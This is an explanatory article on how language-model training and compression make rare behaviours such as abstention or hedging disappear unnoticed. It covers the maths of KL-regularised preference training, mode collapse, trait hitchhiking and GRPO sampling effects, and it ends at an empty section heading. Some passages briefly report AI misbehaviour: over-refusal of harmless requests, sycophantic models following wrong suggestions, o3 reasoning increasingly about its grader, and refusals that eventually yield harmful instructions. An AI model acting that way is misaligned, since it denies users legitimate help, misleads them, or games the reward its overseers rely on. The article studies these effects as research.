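# How training removes rare behaviours from language models, and how developers can detect the loss

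## What is a minority behaviour, and how could one disappear unnoticed?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next, and it can respond to the same prompt in many different ways. A minority behaviour is something the model does in a small share of its responses to a kind of prompt, such as declining to answer, admitting doubt, taking an unusual view or ending a story unexpectedly. Developers train a model in several stages and often compress it afterwards. Each step changes how often the model shows different behaviours, including ones that nobody measured. A minority behaviour can therefore become rarer or vanish while the published test scores go up.

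### Behaviours as rates

A language model "assigns probabilities to text" (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate a response, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the response is complete. The software usually picks at random using these probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can differ.

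A behaviour has a rate, even though any single response either shows it or doesn't. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this rate as the probability that a given prompt produces the behaviour, which can be estimated by sampling many responses and counting those that show it. Many of the prompts examined had probabilities above zero but below 1%. Even prompts that a model refused nearly every time could, after enough attempts, produce the harmful instructions requested.

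A rare behaviour can disappear unnoticed because test sets are small. Jones and colleagues put a typical test set at hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models receive billions of queries a day. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses will be absent from a test of 1,000 responses about nine times in ten, yet it will occur some 100,000 times in a billion queries. If it didn't appear in the test before an update, the same test can't show that the update removed it.

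One can also average a rate over a whole set of prompts, but different patterns of behaviour can produce the same average. A model that declines 3% of the time may always decline on 3 prompts in 100 and never on the rest, or it may occasionally decline on all of them. Declining looks like a response to something in the question only in the first case.

### The training stages

Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer runs the network over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts each next token better. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush,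 then continues with text about the governor of Florida, John McCain and a deadline under a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

That further training is post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People or other models supply example responses, and training raises the probability of each token in them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole responses instead. Annotators compare two responses to one prompt and pick the better. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. The language model then generates responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. Written out, the algorithm maximises

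average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities over responses have moved from the old ones. This second term is the KL penalty. It charges the model for moving away from its starting point, and a larger β means less movement.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of preference pairs but needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a fixed copy of the starting model as the baseline. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is right, for instance by comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution or running tests on code.

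Real models go through several of these stages in sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole pipeline for a family of open models: pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, two shorter stages to finish the base model, then SFT, DPO and RLVR. Each stage starts with the behaviour rates that the previous one produced.

A behaviour's starting rate can determine whether reinforcement learning is able to strengthen it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training under a KL penalty as shifting probability among responses that the pre-trained model could already give. To test the effect of the starting rate, the researchers rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation and gave nothing for a near miss. A model that began at about 3.5% learned the quotation after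 some 40 training steps without progress, while a smaller model that began at about 0.5% never learned it. Size could explain that contrast, but models first trained to suppress the quotation to nearly 0% also failed, because they never produced it and so never earned a reward. A reward that gives partial credit can avoid this problem. With an all-or-nothing reward, however, if one training stage makes a behaviour very rare, the next may be unable to restore it.

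Compression also changes how often a model shows a behaviour. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs or probabilities of a teacher model, which is usually larger. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) counts distillation as a post-training method, though much of the literature treats it mainly as compression. Pruning removes parts of a model, sometimes half its weights. Quantization keeps the weights but stores them with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tests seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets and warns that a compressed model can keep its performance without keeping its safety behaviour.

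### How an average conceals a loss

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts. The model should answer 970 of them. The other 30 have no answer, so the model should decline, which researchers call abstention. An old version of the model abstains on all 30. The new version never abstains but is better at everything else.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 970 answerable prompts | 700 | 740 |
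| Correct abstentions on the other 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 73.0% | 74.0% |

Losing the behaviour completely lowers the overall score by at most 3 points, because only 3% of the prompts call for it. A gain of about 4 points on the other prompts more than offsets this, so anyone who looks only at the overall score sees an improvement. If the test contains no unanswerable prompts, the loss does not change the score.

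The numbers in the table are invented, but updates to real models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, observe that people judge new releases almost entirely by average accuracy. They instead count negative flips, which are questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. They studied five updates of open models, each of which raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On one programming test, each update lost 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the old version had solved. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, had found a similar pattern earlier, before chatbots. When they replaced a text classifier with a larger one, the share of newly wrong answers was about eight times the gain in accuracy.

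*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reports results closer to the invented table. It tested the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but while 11.0% of the questions reliably improved, 10.3% reliably got worse. In physics, only about two questions improved for every three that got worse. Some of this follows from the starting scores, since results on a question that a model always gets right can only get worse. That doesn't explain why Llama got worse at physics while a parallel update of the Qwen models got worse at law. Correct physics answers are not a minority behaviour, but an overall average can hide the loss of either.

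*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) relays a case from another researcher, Pandey, in which variety also disappeared unnoticed. Accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of the outputs fell 6.5-fold. Bajaj separates failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a known measurement would reveal if anybody had set it up. The lost abstentions are the second kind, because scoring the 30 prompts separately would have exposed the loss immediately. But somebody has to think of those prompts beforehand. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations detect only what their designers built them to measure. When they compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on ordinary user prompts, they found a difference in style that nobody had documented.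 The stable version wrote in a more narrative, conversational way and used tables in 0.7% of its responses, compared with 13.9% for a newer preview.

### Four kinds of apparent loss

If someone scores the 30 prompts separately and the new version abstains on hardly any of them, the model could be in any of four conditions. People often confuse these conditions.

Abstention may have become rarer in the model's default behaviour, which is what it does when the prompt asks for no particular view or style. If the tester adds a line such as "say so if the question has no answer" and the abstentions come back, the model can still abstain and has only stopped doing so unprompted. Default and requested behaviour can differ widely. Türkoğlu (2026) reports in *Large Language Models* that InstructGPT, the early RLHF model that OpenAI built from GPT-3, produced less toxic text than GPT-3 only when the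 prompt asked for respectful language. An engineer can repair a changed default with an instruction, but most users won't know that they need one.

If the model no longer abstains even when the prompt asks it to, its steerability (its ability to adopt a behaviour on request) has fallen. This loss is more serious than a changed default, and a test of default behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two. Testers also have to ask the model to abstain, preferably in more than one wording, because a single instruction may fail only because it was badly worded.

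The behaviour may also have moved to other prompts. The new version might answer the 30 unanswerable questions and decline 30 ordinary ones, in which case the total number of abstentions on the test would not change. The choice of test prompts can also make a partial loss look complete. If a model still abstains on unanswerable questions about medicine but not on those about history, a test made up of history questions would suggest that it had stopped abstaining altogether.

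A difference between versions may also be sampling noise, with no change in behaviour. If a model abstains in 3% of its responses, about one in twenty samples of 100 responses will contain no abstentions. Cacioli also compared the two Llama models the usual way, with one response per question. Of the 329 questions that seemed to have changed between right and wrong, 83 showed no reliable change when Cacioli took the ten repeated answers into account. The apparent change between two runs of the same model is the churn floor, and a difference between versions means little unless it exceeds that floor.

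### Intended and unintended narrowing

Much of this narrowing is deliberate. A base model that wanders from a president to a gambling law is not much use as an assistant, and developers want errors and abuse to become rare. Lambert notes that RLHF teaches a model which responses to avoid as well as which to prefer. According to Türkoğlu, InstructGPT added unsupported information in 21% of its responses on tasks such as summarising, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ettinger and colleagues wanted one branch of Olmo 3 to give shorter, more direct answers, so they adjusted the lengths of the responses in its preference data, and long answers became rarer.

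Developers also knowingly accept some losses. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences, the model's scores fell on several public language tests, an effect that researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI reduced the losses by mixing further pre-training into the process, but the model remained worse at some tasks, including translation.

An unintended change is one that was neither a stated goal nor a side effect the developer accepted. Deliberate training can still cause one. If a developer trains a model to be brief and it also stops admitting doubt, the loss of those admissions is unintended. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study such side effects, in which a trait rises or falls although the reward does not target it. Another example involves refusal, which means declining a request because fulfilling it would be harmful. Training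 that makes refusals of dangerous requests more common may also increase over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. That increase is an accepted side effect if the developer tracked over-refusal and judged the increase tolerable, but an unintended change if the developer never checked, even if the model behaves identically in both cases.

The distinction therefore depends on what a developer intended and knew, and outsiders often have no record of either. Kempf and colleagues established that the rate of tables in Gemini's answers had risen about twentyfold, but they could not tell whether Google had intended the increase.

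## Why does preference training turn a small majority into near-unanimity?

Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B. Even if the reward model has learned this 60–40 split exactly, preference training at its usual settings pushes the model towards producing A almost every time. This is because RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model.

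### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of response y under the starting model, π(y) its probability under the new model and r(y) its reward. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's responses. The objective is therefore the average, over those same responses, of

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))

If only the reward counted, the best model would give the top-scoring response every time. The penalty makes it costly to give a response more often than the starting model did. The best compromise is

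π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, training multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. To see why no other model does better, rewrite the reward as β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z and put it back into the objective. The π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The new model affects only the KL divergence in this expression. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats this kind of training as matching a target distribution. DPO has the same optimum.

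Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little unless you know the scale of the rewards. Some papers also use β for the inverse quantity. For example, *TMPO* (2026), a paper on image generators, writes the target with exp(βR), so a larger β there means more concentration on the highest rewards, the opposite of its effect here.

### A 60–40 split, worked through

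Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which assumes that an annotator picks A over B with probability

p = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Rearranging gives a reward gap of r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1 − p)). For a 60–40 split the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Dividing the optimum for A by the optimum for B removes Z:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

So training raises the annotators' odds to the power 1/β. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the new odds at β = 1 are 1.5 to 1, and B's share is 40%, the same as among the annotators. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and B's share falls to 1.7%. At β = 0.05 they are about 3,325 to 1, and B's share is 0.03%. The table gives B's share for this split and two others, all from an even start.

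| Annotators who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 40% | 31% | 1.8% |
| 60% | 40% | 1.7% | 0.03% | effectively 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.0001% | about 1 in a trillion | effectively 0 |

Developers rarely use values of β near the one in the left-hand column. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same optimum to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because any response that has a probability above zero before training still has one afterwards. The proof is mathematically correct, but the remaining probability can be too small to matter in practice. With a 60–40 split and β = 0.01, a model that gave a billion responses a day would need about a million years to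 produce B once.

Assuming an even start is also a simplification. If the starting model gives B 90% of the time, B still appears 13.5% of the time after training at β = 0.1, whereas a B that starts at 10% falls to 0.2%. Uneven starts seem to be common for individual texts. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, one response was vastly more probable than the other under the starting model, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra token makes a text less probable. The formula also applies to two kinds of response, such as answering and declining, if all responses within each kind earn the same reward. The starting odds then come from the total probability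 of each kind.

### What happens without a reward gap

If A and B earn the same reward, the multiplier is exp(0), or 1, and their starting ratio stays the same at any β. The mechanism therefore needs a difference in reward, though a small one is enough if β is small enough. Annotators' preference for familiar text could create this difference. Xiao and colleagues point out that, with no penalty, even a 51–49 split is enough for the reward-maximising model to drop the minority's choice completely.

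RLVR typically gives every right answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0, so correct answers normally earn equal rewards. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem with a common method in 9% of its attempts and a rare method in 1%, and fails in the other 90%. With a small β, training pushes the failures towards zero, so the two methods end up near 90% and 10%. The rare method is now ten times more frequent than before, but still nine times rarer than the common one. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that lowering β further can't change that ratio.

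A rare response can overtake a common one if it scores higher. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a case with two good responses, one scoring 0.75 and the other scoring 1.0 but starting out about 6.7 times rarer. The formula predicts that the two become equally likely at β = 0.132, and in the simulation the rarer response overtook the other as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. A small β therefore concentrates the model on whichever behaviour scores highest, even if it was rare before training.

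### The optimum as a voting rule

Slocum and colleagues analyse this result with social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. They treat the annotators as voters and the trained model as the outcome of the vote. They show that, with two possible responses, the optimal model gives a response preferred by a share p of the population a probability proportional to π₀ × p^(1/β). A proportional system would give a 60% majority 60% of the responses. RLHF and DPO raise each side's share to the tenth power if β = 0.1, or to the hundredth if β = 0.01, before dividing up the responses.

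When there are several options, one can take nearly all the responses even if only a slim majority prefers it. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. They extend the proposition to such cases, as long as the preferences fit the standard model. If all four answers were equally likely before training, then with β = 0.1 the minimum wage would get more than 99.99% of the responses afterwards.

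Whether this is a fault depends on why the annotators disagreed. If they hold different values, the model fails to reflect the views of 45% of them. If they made careless mistakes, favouring the majority helps to remove the errors. Slocum and colleagues note that much of the disagreement in the preference data for their chat experiments, where annotators disagreed on 37% of comparisons, is probably random noise. Annotators may also have no preference, for instance when two responses differ only in a synonym. The reward model receives the same split in all of these cases, so it can't distinguish a minority opinion from a mistake or indifference.

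Their remedy starts from the fact that the KL penalty has two effects. One can rewrite it as

−β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β × entropy of π + β × average of log π₀(y)

The entropy term rewards variety, because entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. The other term rewards responses that the starting model finds likely, which keeps the text coherent. Standard training gives both terms the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives entropy its own weight, α, and leaves β on the other term. The optimum is then proportional to π₀^(β/α) × p^(1/α). If the starting model gives both sides equal probability, a 40% minority gets 1.7% of the responses at α = 0.1, 11.6% at α = 0.2 and its full 40% at α = 1. But a larger α also weakens the reward's influence, so responses that annotators rightly disliked become more common along with the minority views.

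The researchers compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, raising DPO's sampling temperature to make the probabilities of possible next tokens more even. They plotted three measures of quality against three of variety, and Soft Preference Learning offered the better trade-off in all nine combinations. It still did better in six when DPO also used filters that discard unlikely tokens. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept reusing the same name. At a temperature of 1.4, it used more names but also produced strings of non-words, which Soft Preference Learning largely avoided.

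The results on mathematics were more mixed. On hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the more varied model solved 58.3% at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 48.8% for DPO. Raising DPO's temperature slightly, to 1.1, increased its share to 54.1%. But with a single attempt at the easy problems, DPO succeeded 34.2% of the time and the more varied model only 24.3%. Filtering out unlikely tokens removed the more varied model's advantage on the hard GSM8K problems but not on those from MATH, a more difficult collection. Slocum and colleagues found that the best settings lay between standard training and full proportionality, because quality dropped when α was too large.

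Xiao and colleagues had proposed a similar entropy term a year earlier. Because a pure entropy bonus also encourages gibberish, they apply it only to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model. At β = 1, their method reduced the mismatch between Llama-2-7B's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on their own scale. But the text was less varied, with a measured entropy of 0.79 compared with 1.05 under standard RLHF, so matching the annotators' preferences is evidently a different goal from producing varied text.

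### Is the KL penalty to blame, or its direction?

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward and describes the penalty as only opposing the collapse. The formula is consistent with both accounts because they compare the penalty with different alternatives. Without the penalty, the concentration would be total, so the penalty does preserve some variety. But at the usual weights, it preserves much less than a proportional rule would.

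A more common explanation is the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. RLHF uses the reverse KL, which averages over the new model's responses, while the forward KL averages over the starting model's. Researchers often call reverse KL "mode-seeking", meaning that it settles on one peak of a distribution, and forward KL "mass-covering". *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) calls both RLHF and DPO mode-seeking. On this view, a different divergence should preserve variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues for such a change, starting from the observation that RLVR often makes a model better on its first attempt at a problem but worse over many attempts.

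GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the usual labels for reverse and forward KL come from fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks, where reverse KL puts the curve on one peak and forward KL stretches it across both. A language model isn't limited to one bell curve, so it can reproduce a target with two peaks, and fully minimising either divergence would lead it to the same target. But the target itself usually has a single peak. If the target π* gives A 98.3% of the probability, a model that matches it perfectly will produce A 98.3% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues trace the single peak to two common practices. Using a small β exaggerates differences in reward, and giving equal rewards preserves any imbalance in the starting model.

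GX-Chen and colleagues show that replacing the penalty with a forward KL changes the optimum to βπ₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This target can also have a single peak, and equal rewards still preserve the starting ratio. But in the 60–40 example, B would keep 10.8% at β = 0.1 and 5.8% at β = 0.05, compared with 1.7% and 0.03% under the reverse penalty. The comparison is rough because the same β may not represent the same strength in both cases. Still, it suggests that the direction of the KL penalty affects how fast a minority response disappears, even if it isn't the underlying cause, and that Li and colleagues may be right about the remedy.

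Reinforcement learning can preserve old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does, although the labels suggest the opposite because fine-tuning minimises a forward KL. Lambert explains that fine-tuning has to cover the new examples and may take probability away from old behaviour to do so, while reinforcement learning can shift responses the model already produces towards higher reward and leave the rest alone.

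### Where practice departs from the optimum

No real training run reaches π* exactly, and the loss of variety can be much smaller than the formula implies. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the chat model Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model on 10,000 user prompts, using two common reinforcement learning algorithms. They then collected ten responses to each of several creative prompts and counted how many were distinctly different. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the algorithm, a drop well within the margin of error. A measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while the variety of word sequences rose. The starting model was already a chat model, so earlier training may have removed much of its variety.

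Early stopping is one reason for milder results. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly under idealised training. If it grows by the reward gap in each unit of training, then after t units the ratio has been multiplied by exp(t × gap), which is what the penalised optimum gives for β = 1/t. A short run therefore resembles a run with a larger β. Xiao and colleagues agree that stopping early reduces the bias but say that it can't eliminate it, because training still moves the model towards the same target.

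Errors in the reward model can push the result either way. An error of 0.2 in the reward gap multiplies the odds by about 7 at β = 0.1 and by about 55 at β = 0.05. Such an error can create near-unanimity when annotators are evenly split, or make B the more likely response when they lean slightly towards A. The learned gap may also be far too large if annotators judge each pair only once, because the data for that pair then show 100% support for one response, which corresponds to an infinite gap. The model can recover a 60–40 split only by generalising from similar pairs.

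Limited sampling can cause collapse even where the formula predicts none. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either answer equally, as long as the format was right. Under the formula, the model should have kept its starting ratio. But across a range of β values, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which had been more likely from the start. A plausible cause is that each update uses only a handful of responses. If a batch contains four 1s and one badly formatted answer, the update raises the probability of 1, although 2 would have earned the same reward. As 2 becomes rarer, it appears in fewer batches and so has fewer chances to be reinforced.

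GX-Chen and colleagues also tested a corrected reward, which gives good but initially unlikely responses enough extra reward to make all good responses equally probable at the optimum. In many runs of the same task, the model then learned to give 1 and 2 almost equally often. In the creative test, the number of distinct responses rose to between 4.14 and 4.62, but the measure of difference in meaning did not improve.

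Finally, the penalty a program applies may differ from the one in the formula. Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible responses, so training software estimates it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined four ways of doing this. All four use estimates that are right on average, but only one also pushes the model in the right direction on average. One of the others exerts no average pull towards the starting model, whatever the value of β. The version in GRPO, a popular algorithm for RLVR, is also biased, although it trained stably in the paper's experiments. Some RLVR runs omit the penalty, and the equivalence with reverse KL then no longer holds (RLHF Book, *Lecture 10*). The β in a published training recipe is therefore an unreliable guide to how much of a minority behaviour survived.

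## How can a behaviour vanish when the reward never looks at it?

In the 60–40 example, response B almost disappears because the reward model scores it lower, but many behaviours have no score of their own. A program that checks mathematics answers does not score whether the model hedged, which method it used or how it worded the explanation. Such behaviours can still become rarer if they tend to occur in wrong answers, because training removes them along with the errors. They can also become rarer if they are so uncommon that training seldom samples them, while it keeps reinforcing the responses it does sample.

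### How selection acts on an unrewarded trait

Soubki and colleagues call such unrewarded changes trait hitchhiking. Animal breeders know the effect. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev selected silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails. In 1970, George Price published an equation for how the average of a trait changes under natural selection, and Soubki and colleagues show that the equation also holds for a language model in training.

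Give each response a score s for the trait. For hedging, s is 1 if the response hedges and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average of s over the model's responses, which here is simply the rate of hedging. A training update multiplies each response's probability by some factor ω, so the new trait level is the average of ω × s over the old model's responses. The new probabilities must add up to 1, which means that the average of ω is exactly 1. Therefore

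change in T = average(ω × s) − average(s)

= average(ω × s) − average(ω) × average(s)

= Cov(ω, s)

The trait becomes more common if training favours the responses that have it, for whatever reason, and less common if training favours the others. The reward is not a term in the equation and affects the trait only by changing ω.

The full Price equation has a second part, the transmission term, which is the average of ω × Δs, where Δs is the change in the same response's score between the old model and the new one. This term is zero for a trait measured from the text alone, because a hedged sentence is hedged whichever model wrote it. It matters for traits measured inside the network, because training can change how the model represents them.

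Suppose that 10% of a model's responses hedge and that an update multiplies the probability of each hedged response by 0.8. The average of ω × s is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the covariance is 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02 and the share of hedged responses falls to 8%. If every update has the same effect, only about 1% of responses hedge after ten updates. The other responses become only about 2% more likely after the first update, so the rest of the model's output would look much the same.

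The probabilities of a model's responses add up to 1 for each prompt, so the reward directly changes them only through differences between responses to the same prompt. It directly selects against hedging only when hedged answers do worse than plain answers to the same question. Abstention is the extreme case, because a checker that accepts only the right answer marks every abstention wrong. If hedged and plain answers to each question are right equally often, the reward directly favours neither, even if the model hedges mainly on hard questions and gets most of them wrong. All prompts share one set of weights, however, so training on one question can also change the responses to others.

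### What the experiments tested

Soubki and colleagues began with a simulation of 512 prompts, each with 16 possible responses. Every response had a hidden quality, which set its chance of earning a reward, and a yes-or-no trait, which did not affect the reward. They varied how common the trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality across runs. After 2,000 updates with GRPO, the trait had become more common where the correlation was positive and less common where it was negative, although the reward rule never changed. A trait that no response had at the start could not become more or less common.

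Their tests on language models concern sycophancy and internal features, not the loss of rare behaviours. For the sycophancy test, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small chat model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, with three runs at each level. When the trained models were then given wrong suggestions, those from the 10% and 25% runs ignored almost all of them. But one of the three models at 50%, and two of the three at both 75% and 90%, followed nearly every wrong suggestion. Following suggestions often earned reward in those runs, so the result looks more like a learned shortcut than like the change in the foxes' ears.

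The other test used Qwen3.5-2B-Base and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The researchers tracked 15 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate components. Features initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of the change happened within the first five of 20 updates, while accuracy kept improving. The researchers had discarded any feature active in fewer than 10% of samples, so the test left out rare features.

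In both tests the covariance closely matched the measured change, with a correlation of 0.98 for the internal features. Because the Price equation is an identity, true of any update, the match mainly shows that its terms can be estimated from samples. The equation can't forecast a loss, because ω is known only after the update, and Soubki and colleagues themselves describe it as a way of accounting for changes. They did not test whether hitchhiking can take a behaviour from 1% to nearly zero. To counter an unwanted trait, they suggest subtracting a multiple of its score from the reward. A developer could instead add a multiple of a trait's score to protect a trait worth keeping, but somebody would first have to name the trait and write a scorer for it.

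Unrewarded traits also change in much larger training runs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites earlier findings that OpenAI's o3 reasoned more and more about its grader over one reinforcement learning run. It hypothesises that tracking the grader helps a model earn reward under almost any reward scheme. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It focuses mainly on the spread of misaligned traits, but when any yes-or-no trait becomes more common, its opposite becomes less common by the same amount.

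### Responses that training never samples

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, often 8 or 16, and assigns each a reward. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

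A behaviour that appears in 1% of responses is absent from a group of eight responses 92% of the time (0.99^8 ≈ 0.92), and from a group of 16 about 85% of the time. Training can't reinforce the behaviour in those groups, however good it would have been, but it can reinforce the alternatives.

A behaviour can also lose some of its existing share when it doesn't appear in a group. Suppose a model answers a question correctly without a hedge 59% of the time, correctly with a hedge 1% of the time and wrongly 40% of the time. A group of eight answers happens to contain five plain correct answers and three wrong ones. If each of the three kinds is treated as a single response and the learning rate is 1, the update rule from Soubki and colleagues' simulation raises plain correct answers to 79% and lowers wrong answers to 20%. It also lowers hedged answers from 1% to 0.82%, even though they are always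 correct.

The same calculation gives the opposite result on a question that the model usually gets wrong. If 29% of answers are plain and correct, 70% are wrong, and the group contains two correct answers and six wrong ones, the hedged share rises from 1% to 1.1%. The wrong answers lose more probability than the plain correct ones would have gained alone, and some of that probability goes to the hedged answers. With these settings, a behaviour that training fails to sample becomes rarer when plain correct answers make up more than roughly 40% of the total, and more common when they make up less. This threshold moves towards 50% as the learning rate shrinks.

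### Why the more common of two good answers pulls ahead

Larger groups would not remove the problem entirely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyses training without any sampling error. The abstract ties the drift between two outcomes to the difference in their rewards, which would leave equally good outcomes at their starting ratio. The theorem inside the paper is less reassuring. It states that the logarithm of the ratio between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

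p(i) × a(i) − p(j) × a(j)

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, meaning how far its reward exceeds the model's current average. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the more common one has the larger p and so pulls ahead.

The model in the earlier example starts by using a common method in 9% of attempts and a rare one in 1%, and the KL-regularised optimum preserves that ratio. The theorem describes training without a KL penalty, and its equation gives a very different path.

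| Attempts that still fail | Common method | Rare method |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (start) | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 48% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 89% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 98.6% | 0.4% |

The rare method becomes more frequent while training is removing failures, then falls below its starting frequency. By the last row, the common method is more than 200 times as frequent as the rare one. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also discusses this kind of rich-get-richer dynamic, in a study of how a model's starting point affects later reinforcement learning. Real networks will not follow the table exactly, because different methods share weights. The drift also slows as the failures run out, since the advantages shrink towards zero, and a KL penalty gives training a different end point. These are reasons to doubt the claim in *Expected Return* that the collapse is inevitable.

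Training can also favour an outcome because more routes lead to it. In a demonstration on a grid, two destinations earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. Under GRPO, attempts reached both destinations early in training, but later nearly all went to the one with 35 paths. An answer that a model can word in many ways might have a similar advantage.

The paper's remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group. Suppose a group has eight correct responses, each with a reward of 1, and six use method A while two use method B. Each A response then earns 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B response earns 1/0.25, or 4, so both methods receive a total of 8. Training with this rule can converge to a model that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

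The researchers tried it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many valid answers, and measured what share of those answers the trained model could find. That share rose from 16.0% with ordinary GRPO to 43.9% on puzzles about cause and effect, from 31.6% to 90.0% on three-dimensional structures, and from 9.5% to 60.7% on logical programs. In a drug-design task, the number of distinct molecules above a strict quality threshold rose from 418 with an established method to 1,580.

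The correction works only when the rare outcome appears in the group. With groups of four, recovery on the cause-and-effect puzzles was 17.6%, hardly better than ordinary GRPO. If an outcome with a true rate of 1% appears once among eight responses, its measured frequency is 12.5%, so the method multiplies its reward by 8 instead of 100. Developers also need a rule for deciding when two responses count as the same outcome, which is much easier to write for molecules than for essays.

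### When a model loses its alternative methods

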